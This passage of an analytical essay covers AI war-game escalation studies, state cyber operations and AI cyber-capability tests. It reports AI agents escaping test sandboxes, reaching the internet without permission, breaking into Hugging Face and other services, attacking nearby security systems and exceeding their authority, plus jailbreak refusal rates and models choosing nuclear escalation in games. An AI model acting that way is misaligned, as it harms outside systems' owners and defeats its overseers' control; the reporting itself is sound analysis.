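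The deadlines may not be the only cause, because games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the leader's government faced destruction, and the leader was told that all options must be considered. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

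The scoring also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, but conceding would usually have brought it closer to losing. The main drawbacks of nuclear use in the game were weaker forces and the risk of a stronger reply, whereas a real leader would also have to consider the deaths.

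These models used nuclear weapons far more often than the human teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, only 9 percent of which did so in the second scenario, but the models also had more chances, because they played many turns while each human team wrote one plan per scenario. If two sides each had a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in about 90 percent of 12-turn games. Payne cites a fairer comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national security experts the same American–Chinese crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

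Governments are unlikely to let a language model decide whether to launch, and several have pledged to keep people in control. Payne agrees that nobody proposes it, but argues that his results still matter because armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and may come to use it to judge how a rival will escalate. However, his models played leaders and did not advise them, so his simulations cannot show whether a president would accept a model's advice to attack. War games that test how AI influences people who make hard decisions under pressure could show this, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for them.

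### From players to presidents

In an earlier survey of conflict experiments, Abbink warned that an artificial setting may make results less applicable to the outside world. The most obvious difference is the small sums at stake, but in theory they should not matter, because multiplying every loss in the threshold formula by a million would not change the level of fear that justifies a strike.

Laboratory games probably exaggerate how readily leaders would strike, because a player who clicks a red button kills nobody. Truman and Eisenhower had moral objections to a surprise attack that a player with 700 yen at stake does not have to overcome. However, a leader who believed that millions of lives depended on the next ten minutes might be far more frightened than any player.

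Role-play comes closer to a real decision. Schelling recalled that players in American war games came to believe the crisis was real or could be. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, one team overruled and removed its head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. But only 16 percent of the players claimed nuclear expertise, and all the players knew that their decisions would not start a real war.

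Using experts as participants might not change the direction of the results. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 comparisons in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time. Other studies have found larger gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, so the finding that an exploit encourages attacks on nuclear forces is more likely to hold for real governments than the specific figure of 21 percent.

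Language models are weaker evidence of how human leaders would behave. They learn from human writing, including Cold War strategy, so they may repeat familiar arguments for escalation without the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne suggests this explanation but cannot test it. His results are better evidence about the models themselves, though developers have since released newer versions.

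There has been no recent nuclear war to check these methods against. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, which describes another experimental war game, quotes the British official Michael Quinlan's remark that there is "no empirical data beyond 1945" on how events might unfold once someone uses nuclear weapons.

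## What states' cyber operations show

Governments have been breaking into each other's computers since at least the 1990s, so the claim that cyber capabilities favour attack can be checked against the record. Most of these operations are espionage, which copies information and leaves the system working, whereas a cyberattack disrupts, damages or takes over the system.

### Why cyber seemed to favour attack

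An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard every machine, supplier and careless employee. *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* (Huntley and Shives) collects several versions of this argument. Lucas Kello pointed out that private companies own much of the infrastructure a state has to protect, which splits up the defence. Andrew Krepinevich concluded that an attacker with the same resources as the defender would win. Even if flaws are equally hard for both sides to find, the defender also has to repair them on every machine. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a study in which about 30 percent of published flaws were still unrepaired after a month.

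Attackers can also hide who they are. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators later traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. If the United States had retaliated within hours, it might have attacked the wrong country.

A program also costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a second missile costs about as much as the first, and anyone who obtains the program can use it. In 2017 Russian hackers released the malware now known as NotPetya in Ukraine. It included a hacking tool leaked from the American National Security Agency, spread around the world, and did about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate.

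If these arguments are right, cyberspace belongs in Jervis's "doubly dangerous" category, where attack has the advantage and observers cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Huntley and Shives add that states can develop cyber capabilities almost invisibly. A country that has decided not to prepare cyberattacks therefore has no good way to prove it.

### Breaking in and getting a result

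Breaking into a system is often easy, but getting a politically useful result from it is harder. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argued that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical equipment. Slayton's policy brief based on that article, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, explains that an attacker trying to sabotage a factory has to understand the factory as well as its computers. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so the attacker may need spies on the ground.

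Slayton thinks attackers have mostly succeeded because they had simple goals and faced badly managed defences. A well-run organisation knows its own systems, can check software before using it and can keep looking for flaws. She concludes that an offence–defence balance is meaningful only for a particular operation between particular opponents. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance for armies in the same way.

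Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that people who think cyberspace favors attackers are confusing easy deception with easy attack. An attacker who depends on staying hidden has to hold back, because discovery could ruin the operation or bring retaliation. Defenders can deceive as well, for example by planting false information for intruders to steal. In a later book, Lindsay reasons that if technology helps spies, it should help spy-catchers just as much.

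Defenders have other advantages. The strategist Colin Gray compared cyberattacks to the bombing of Britain in the Second World War, when the country absorbed the damage and fought on. Joseph Nye pointed out that cyberspace, unlike natural terrain, was built by people, who can rebuild it to suit the defence.

Much of this debate rests on plausible reasoning and few measurements. Huntley and Shives, citing a 2014 essay by Keir Lieber, note that scholars have rarely applied offence–defence theory systematically to cyberspace. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars still appear to lean towards thinking that attackers have the advantage, but they have not reached a consensus.

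### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010 and generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. Axelrod and Iliev report that Stuxnet temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges.

In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton summarises her estimates of what each side spent as hundreds of millions of dollars for the attackers and tens of millions for Iran. If the figures were $300 million and $30 million, the attackers would have spent ten times as much as Iran, a large advantage for the defence. The attackers' greatest expense was intelligence about the plant.

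Other estimates of the attackers' costs vary widely. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) describes an investigation by the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that put the development cost at $1 billion. Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security company Kaspersky, suggested $20 million, according to a SecurityWeek article quoted in a comment on Cluley's *Stuxnet*. If Iran spent $30 million, the ratio of the attackers' costs to Iran's would be about 33 on the highest estimate and 0.7 on the lowest. The lowest estimate would reverse Slayton's finding, but it may leave out much of the cost of spying. Slayton claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

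An attack can be worth making even if it costs far more than the defence. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year and that Stuxnet delayed it by less than three months. Axelrod and Iliev put the delay at about six months. At that value, a two-month delay would be worth about $1.7 billion, more than the highest estimate of the attack's cost. This calculation is crude, because delaying a programme is not the same as stopping it, and Slayton thinks the attack probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium. But it supports her view that leaders were not thinking mainly about cost.

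Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant that was cheap to protect. Slayton replied that she chose it because it had influenced both sides of the debate. Some scholars had cited it to show that cyberattack is easy, and others to show that it is hard. Her estimate refutes the claim that attack is always cheaper than defense, but it cannot show what a typical operation costs.

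### Use it or lose it

Secret access to a network, like a zero-day, can disappear at any time, for example if the target replaces a machine without knowing that anyone was inside. This gives the holder a reason to act soon. But an attack may reveal the method and lead the target to repair the flaw, which is a reason to save the capability for an important occasion.

Axelrod and Iliev model this choice with two probabilities. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that an unused capability will still work next year, and stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work after being used. The stakes vary from year to year, and the holder acts only when they reach a chosen threshold. If *q* is the chance that they reach it in a given year, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is the weight given to next year relative to this one, the capability is worth

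*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

In their example, a die roll sets the stakes each year and *w* is 0.9. If a capability has an 80 percent chance of surviving unused and a 40 percent chance of surviving use, using it on every roll gives a value of 5.47. Waiting for a 3 or higher gives 5.77, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.94.

| Chance of surviving a year unused | Chance of surviving use | Lowest roll worth acting on |
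|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 80% | 40% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 70% | 1 |

A capability is worth using at once if it is perishable or if the holder can probably use it again. Waiting makes sense when a capability would last unused but would probably not survive use. The case for waiting is stronger when the most important occasions are rare. For example, if the stakes double with each higher roll, from 1 to 32, the lowest roll worth acting on in the second row rises from 3 to 4.

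Evidence on how long flaws last favours waiting to use them. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of hundreds of browser flaws within three years. That suggests a persistence close to 1, at least for capabilities that depend on such flaws. Persistence falls as more people look for flaws to sell, which gives holders reason to act sooner. AI systems that find flaws quickly would have the same effect.

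Axelrod and Iliev think the model explains the timing of Stuxnet. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, any of which might have been patched, but its designers hid it carefully and it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, and in the model, immediate use is best under these conditions. They also apply the model to a 2012 attack, which they attribute to Iran, on 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The company noticed the attack promptly and cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste, which they explain by Iran's wish to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

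These cases are a weak test because researchers who estimate the stakes after an attack can make almost any timing look sensible. Axelrod and Iliev do identify one apparent mistake, from outside cyber operations. In 2010 China cut off rare-earth exports to Japan over a detained fishing captain. They argue that this wasted a lasting advantage on a minor dispute, because importers then began to develop other suppliers. Yet China gained considerable leverage over the United States when it restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, so a capability can survive exposure if its targets are slow to remove the weakness.

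The model also assumes that using a capability always brings some gain. But sabotage in peacetime might achieve nothing and provoke retaliation, and then the holder would do better to lose the capability than to use it.

The model also leaves out a rival who might strike first, a gap Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge. A cyberattack, unlike a strike on an air force caught on the ground, usually leaves the victim's hackers, tools and knowledge intact, so the victim can still respond. Striking first therefore gives little advantage unless the attack disables other weapons, as players in the war game on nuclear command hoped it would.

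### Entering a network to defend one's own

Governments also break into foreign networks to get warning of attacks. A defender watching a rival's hackers may learn what they are planning and prepare for it. Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a rival who finds such an intrusion is unlikely to see it as defensive. Slayton agrees that the same intrusion could serve attack or defense and that only the intention differs.

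Planning for war makes the problem worse. Gaining access to an important network may take months or years, so a government that might want it in a crisis has to seek it in peacetime. According to press reports, the United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear talks failed and war followed. In June 2017 the Washington Post reported that President Obama had also approved work on implants in Russian infrastructure. Defense One (2017) pointed out that Russia would probably see such implants as offensive and respond with measures that would threaten the United States.

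A government that discovers a rival in one of its networks may conclude that an attack is coming or that the rival is only preparing for contingencies. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that this judgement depends on how much the government trusts the rival, how important the network is and how much the government fears intrusions in general. If it expects an imminent attack, it might escalate or try to pre-empt it.

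A government should also be less alarmed by an intrusion when intrusions are common. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is about to attack, and that any attacker would certainly enter its power grid first. If a rival not planning an attack would enter the grid only 5 percent of the time, finding the rival there should raise the government's estimate to 51 percent. If a rival not planning an attack would enter half the time, the estimate should rise only to about 10 percent. Routine spying makes each discovery less alarming, but it makes preparations for a real attack harder to recognise.

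Public records contain no clear case of a state attacking pre-emptively because it found an intruder. The evidence supports Buchanan's argument better as an explanation of why rivals distrust each other than of how wars begin.

### Datasets of cyber disputes

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled one of the first datasets of cyber conflict between states. They found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had engaged in it between 2001 and 2011, and that most incidents were minor. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen later examined operations from 2000 to 2016 for the Cato Institute and found few attempts at a dramatic or decisive effect. The operations rarely forced an opponent to change its behaviour, and even more rarely led to a response in kind.

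This is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap attacks and hidden identities would produce rapid escalation. Valeriano believes states are showing restraint. Slayton's work suggests they may also find serious attacks difficult and expensive. The difference matters in a crisis because a government can abandon restraint much faster than it can complete years of preparation. The datasets record what states did, so they cannot easily separate the two explanations.

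Leaders sometimes use a cyberattack in place of a more violent one. In June 2019 President Trump called off air strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. Choices like this may partly explain why the datasets show little escalation, since the government making them already wanted to avoid a wider conflict.

In 2018 the United States adopted a policy of confronting hackers in foreign networks before they reached American ones. Valeriano and Jensen warned that the policy raised the risk of escalation without making operations more effective. No cyber operation is known to have started a war since then, but American operations are often secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the policy has made.

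### Viasat and the war in Ukraine

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers attacked a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The network's customers included the Ukrainian armed forces. The attack disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, an operator lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity. Western governments formally blamed Russia about eleven weeks later.

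The timing fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, because Russia could expect the attack to be noticed at once and had little reason to save the capability for a more important day. The military benefit is less clear. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications but later said the army had used the satellite link mainly as a backup. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv, and replacement satellite terminals from SpaceX began to arrive within days.

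Russia attacked Ukrainian networks throughout the war. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET stopped an attack on the electricity grid that officials said could have cut power to about two million people. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said they had been in its systems since at least May. After more than half a year of access, they disrupted service for only a few days and lost the element of surprise. Missiles and drones did far more lasting damage to Ukraine's infrastructure.

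Ukraine may have been an unusually difficult target, and the same attacks might have achieved more against a country with less practice at defending itself. Ukraine had been doing so since Russian hackers caused blackouts there in 2015 and 2016, and Western governments and companies helped it. Russian leaders also expected a quick victory and may have wanted to capture the networks intact.

More recent operations have also had mixed results. In December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but failed to cut off heat or electricity. Polish officials suspected Russia. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump hinted that the United States had turned off the lights in Caracas. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that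 Cyber Command had helped prepare the way. Outsiders cannot tell how much this contributed to the raid without details of what Cyber Command did.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had entered infrastructure networks in the United States, including Guam, which has military bases that American forces would need in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 the agencies said that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They reported intrusions in communications, energy, transport and water. They concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage.

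China denied responsibility. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting with American officials the previous December, and that the Americans took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan. If this account is correct, China may have wanted the access partly to deter American intervention. But the same access could also support a surprise attack on Taiwan by delaying the American response.

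Volt Typhoon is also evidence about the pressure to use a capability before losing it. After the discovery, American agencies began removing the hackers and helping companies to find them. China had reason to expect its access to shrink, yet no known disruption followed. An attack in peacetime would have brought China little and might have started a war. In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might be more willing to attack before losing access, especially if they already expected to fight.

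American leaders might find intruders in a port's computers without knowing whether China planned to use the access that night or had simply kept it for years. Removing the intruders would make the port safer, but it could convince China that the United States was preparing for war.

### Constant competition and surprise attack

Known cyber operations look more like constant competition below the level of war than like surprise attacks by computer alone. States spy on each other continuously, disrupt services occasionally and rarely cause lasting physical damage. Where cyberattacks have accompanied a surprise attack, as in Ukraine, the attacker relied mainly on troops or aircraft. Even so, a brief loss of communications could matter a great deal if it came when a few hours decided the outcome.

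Researchers disagree about how far public cases can support such conclusions. Valeriano thinks enough breaches become public for systematic study. Slayton replies that governments and companies conceal many breaches, and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of an intrusion. Exercises do not supply the missing data either. When she asked an organiser of an American cyber defence exercise in 2015 how many attempts a successful intrusion took, he said nobody had recorded them.

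Secrecy can make the record of cyber operations look more destructive than it is, if researchers learn of a larger share of attacks than of spying. Suppose states carried out 1,000 spying operations and 20 destructive attacks, and researchers learned of 10 percent of the spying and 80 percent of the attacks. Destructive attacks would then make up 14 percent of their dataset (16 of 116 cases), but only 2 percent of all operations. The record can also look too peaceful if victims mistake sabotage for an accident, as Iran's engineers may have done while Stuxnet was hidden.

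Access that a state has gained to a rival's systems but not yet used in an attack is hard to count. A government that has broken into a rival's power grid and is waiting for a war to disrupt it leaves no damage for researchers to record, and the rival may not know about the intrusion.

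## Artificial intelligence: capability tests and developers' conduct

Most recorded state cyber operations needed skilled people, often for months. AI that did part of their work would reduce the skilled labour needed for attacks. It would also reduce the labour needed to find and repair flaws, so its overall effect on the offence–defence balance isn't obvious. Competition among the companies that build such AI may lead them to release it earlier.

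### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can attack simulated networks without human help. In a simulation called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model was the first to complete every step. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

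| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (undefended) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (undefended) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (strong security settings) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
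| | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Each version had ten attempts, so the rise from 3 to 6 may be due to chance. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done.

AISI also tracks how quickly these skills improve. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

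AISI can't tell whether those two models began a faster trend, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The earlier trend is better supported. Its doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and the research organisation METR found a similar figure, about 4.2 months, in its tests of general software work.

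In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulation in which nobody had planted a route for the attacker. The models had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password, without instructions from AISI on how to do it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models ran experiments on the network's defences and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about ten weeks later, the median was 15.4 hours and $168.

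Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-guarded company's network. Its security software worked automatically, but no staff watched for intruders. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out that many real networks may be less secure than this one. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

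These tests measure attack skill but not defence. The offence–defence balance is the ratio between the costs of attack and defence, and AISI has estimated only the cost of attack. Defence would be cheaper than a $168 attack if software that reliably caught it cost $50 per attempt, but not if the software cost $5,000. The $168 also excludes much of what a real operation needs. Slayton found that the largest expense of the Stuxnet attack was intelligence about the plant, and the ability to take over a Windows network does not give a model the knowledge needed to damage centrifuges.

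A test by the AI security company Irregular suggests that AI models' attack skills are improving at different rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. If that pattern holds, companies that watch their networks closely have less to fear from the new models than companies that rely on keeping intruders out.

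### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it gave a model the rating for the first time.

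Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests with human experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

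Irregular agreed that Astra could endanger real systems but found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two assessments may differ because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's experts tested a browser and an operating system, AISI tested a network without guards, and Irregular used its own scenarios. The Critical rating is best read as OpenAI's reason for adding safeguards, and is weak evidence about whether attackers now have the advantage.

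### The time to exploit and the time to patch

A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until the defender repairs it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit before the software's maker finds it, writes a patch, and gets every user to install it. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed, then attack users who haven't updated.

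The table uses invented times, counted from the day the maker releases the patch.

| | Attackers have an exploit | A user installs the patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 |
| AI speeds up attackers only | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| AI speeds up both sides | Day 1 | Day 5 | 4 |
| Users install within hours | Day 1 | Day 0 | 0 |

In the third row both sides are faster, and the user is safer than before AI. Whether that happens depends mostly on how quickly updates are installed, which may be the step AI speeds up least. A hospital has to check that an update won't disable its equipment and find a time when it can switch the equipment off. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours instead of days. That would be a large change, since many published flaws have stayed unrepaired for over a month.

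Faster repair of vulnerabilities could reduce the number of usable exploits but give their holders more reason to use them early in a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev's model favours early use of capabilities that will not last.

### A head start for defenders

A developer can try to give defenders an advantage over attackers by letting them use a new model first. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version usually refuses requests to use these capabilities. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to block the forbidden requests that the model does not refuse.

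The head start lasts until attackers have a comparable model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its restrictions. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that such models now trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

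Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a widely used program, and defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month.

| Defenders' head start | Flaws left if they repair 30% a month | Flaws left if they repair 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 3 | 35 |
| 7 months | 8 | 48 |
| 4 months | 24 | 66 |

A short head start helps quick defenders much more than slow ones. In four months, defenders who repair 30 percent of their remaining flaws each month remove about three quarters of them, while those who repair 10 percent remove only about a third. The calculation assumes that no attacker gains the same capabilities early, but a hostile government might build a similar model, steal one, or find a prompt that defeats the restrictions.

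Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level of cyber skill during 2027. That forecast assumes the gap between open and closed models stays about the same, and AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in closed ones.

OpenAI has used AI to defend its own research systems. In September 2026 an AI agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then set other AI agents to look for ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed these flaws and told the makers of the affected software, but still decided to train its most capable models with no internet access at all. Even with expert staff and the best available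 models, OpenAI did not trust patching alone, and most defenders can't disconnect their systems so easily.

### Why a single verdict is doubtful

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University asked in 2025 whether AI would favour attack or defence in cyberspace. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, he collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might change each one. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders can observe their own networks and decide how to arrange them. An AI that easily tries thousands of ways in would make that one success more likely, and one that monitors networks continuously would improve defenders' ability to observe them.

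Lohn concludes that there is no single answer, because the effect depends on how far AI advances, who can use it and who is defending. A large bank can pay people to watch its systems around the clock, but a small company cannot. He also doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable, because the term can refer to the likelihood of attack, the money each side spends, the damage done or the power to coerce. Even estimates of what an attack costs differ by as much as a factor of a million.

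He wrote before the 2026 test results and called his assessments preliminary. Those results support the items on his list that favour attackers, because they show that AI can already do skilled work that attackers once had to hire people for. They do not show how much the same models help defenders. AI has probably made attack cheaper relative to defence, at least for now, when the target is an organisation that patches slowly and does little monitoring. No published test shows whether the same is true for a well-run organisation with early access to the best models.

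### Commercial pressure

Companies rarely admit to releasing a system before they think it is ready, so evidence of early deployment is indirect. Some of the clearest comes from Anthropic, which had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and made a pause depend on having a significant lead over its competitors.

The revised policy follows the logic of the race models. A developer that stops while close rivals continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But if every leading company adopted the same policy, none would pause when the race was close, which is when those models predict the most corner-cutting.

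The companies also compete for investors. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI later put its listing off until 2027. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's listing and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The timing may be a coincidence, because OpenAI had needed to replace a cancelled model since September.

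Several accidents that summer might also suggest haste. During testing in July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had acted against outside systems without permission. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

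The models in the Hugging Face break-in were running without their usual restrictions because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them. The companies had underestimated their systems. A company with no competitors could have made the same mistake, so the accidents are weaker evidence of a race than the change in Anthropic's policy is.

### Pauses and delays

Competition did not stop OpenAI from slowing down several times in 2026.

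| What OpenAI held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of its most advanced models | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access on 20 September | 11 days |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not stay within its authority as well as OpenAI wanted | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

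OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses were short. If a rival kept improving at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of task its models could complete would grow by about 7 percent in two weeks and by about a third in two months. A company several months ahead could easily accept a two-week delay. A two-month delay would give up more of its lead, and OpenAI came close to that when it cancelled a finished model and took nearly two months to release another.

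OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Anthropic then paused some of its own training, as Fortune (2026) reported at the start of September, and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. Both companies have since said that pacing development would make sense. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would not slow down alone. The pauses look more like the behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which profit-seeking firms slow down once a disaster seems likely enough to threaten their own profits.

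But each of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are poor evidence that it would stop in time to prevent a first serious accident. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the same weeks it was judging Astra.

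A good result for one model did not carry over to its successor. OpenAI had tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of tests. Within a month, OpenAI was holding back the next Astra because it did not keep to its instructions well enough.

This evidence does not establish whether OpenAI released Astra prematurely, because nobody can observe when it would have released the model if it had no rivals. The delays do show that competition does not make every company release as soon as it can. Competition may still lead companies to spend less time looking for problems, even if they delay a release over the ones they can see. It may also encourage some caution, because customers and investors have reason to avoid a company whose models break into other people's computers.

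### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials often describe AI as a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has argued against regulation, saying it would help competitors. If China is trying to reach superintelligence first, American restraint could leave the United States facing a much stronger rival.

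Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They find that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that aim, and they do not yet see as much secrecy and control over technology as in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted nearly all of the story of a race between the two countries. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation and know more about AI than the officials they advise.

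A self-interested claim can still be true. China's public behaviour is limited evidence of its aims, because a government seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to hide the attempt. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies are also close behind. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, matched the cyber skills of an Anthropic model released four months earlier.

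That closeness shows strong competition in AI, but it does not show that the Chinese government wants to be first to superintelligence. Giving a model away is an odd choice for a country trying to build a secret lead, though it makes sense for one that wants customers abroad or a smaller American lead. The American government hasn't acted consistently either. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China with conditions. A government convinced that the winner would dominate the world would probably not let its rival buy the equipment, unless it thought relying on American chips would hold China back.

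The public evidence therefore points much more strongly to a commercial and industrial contest than to a race between governments to build superintelligence. Chinese budgets, orders for computing power and internal plans would be better evidence. Without them, American officials are in a similar position to the analysts in the late 1950s who estimated Soviet missile production from what the factories could have made.

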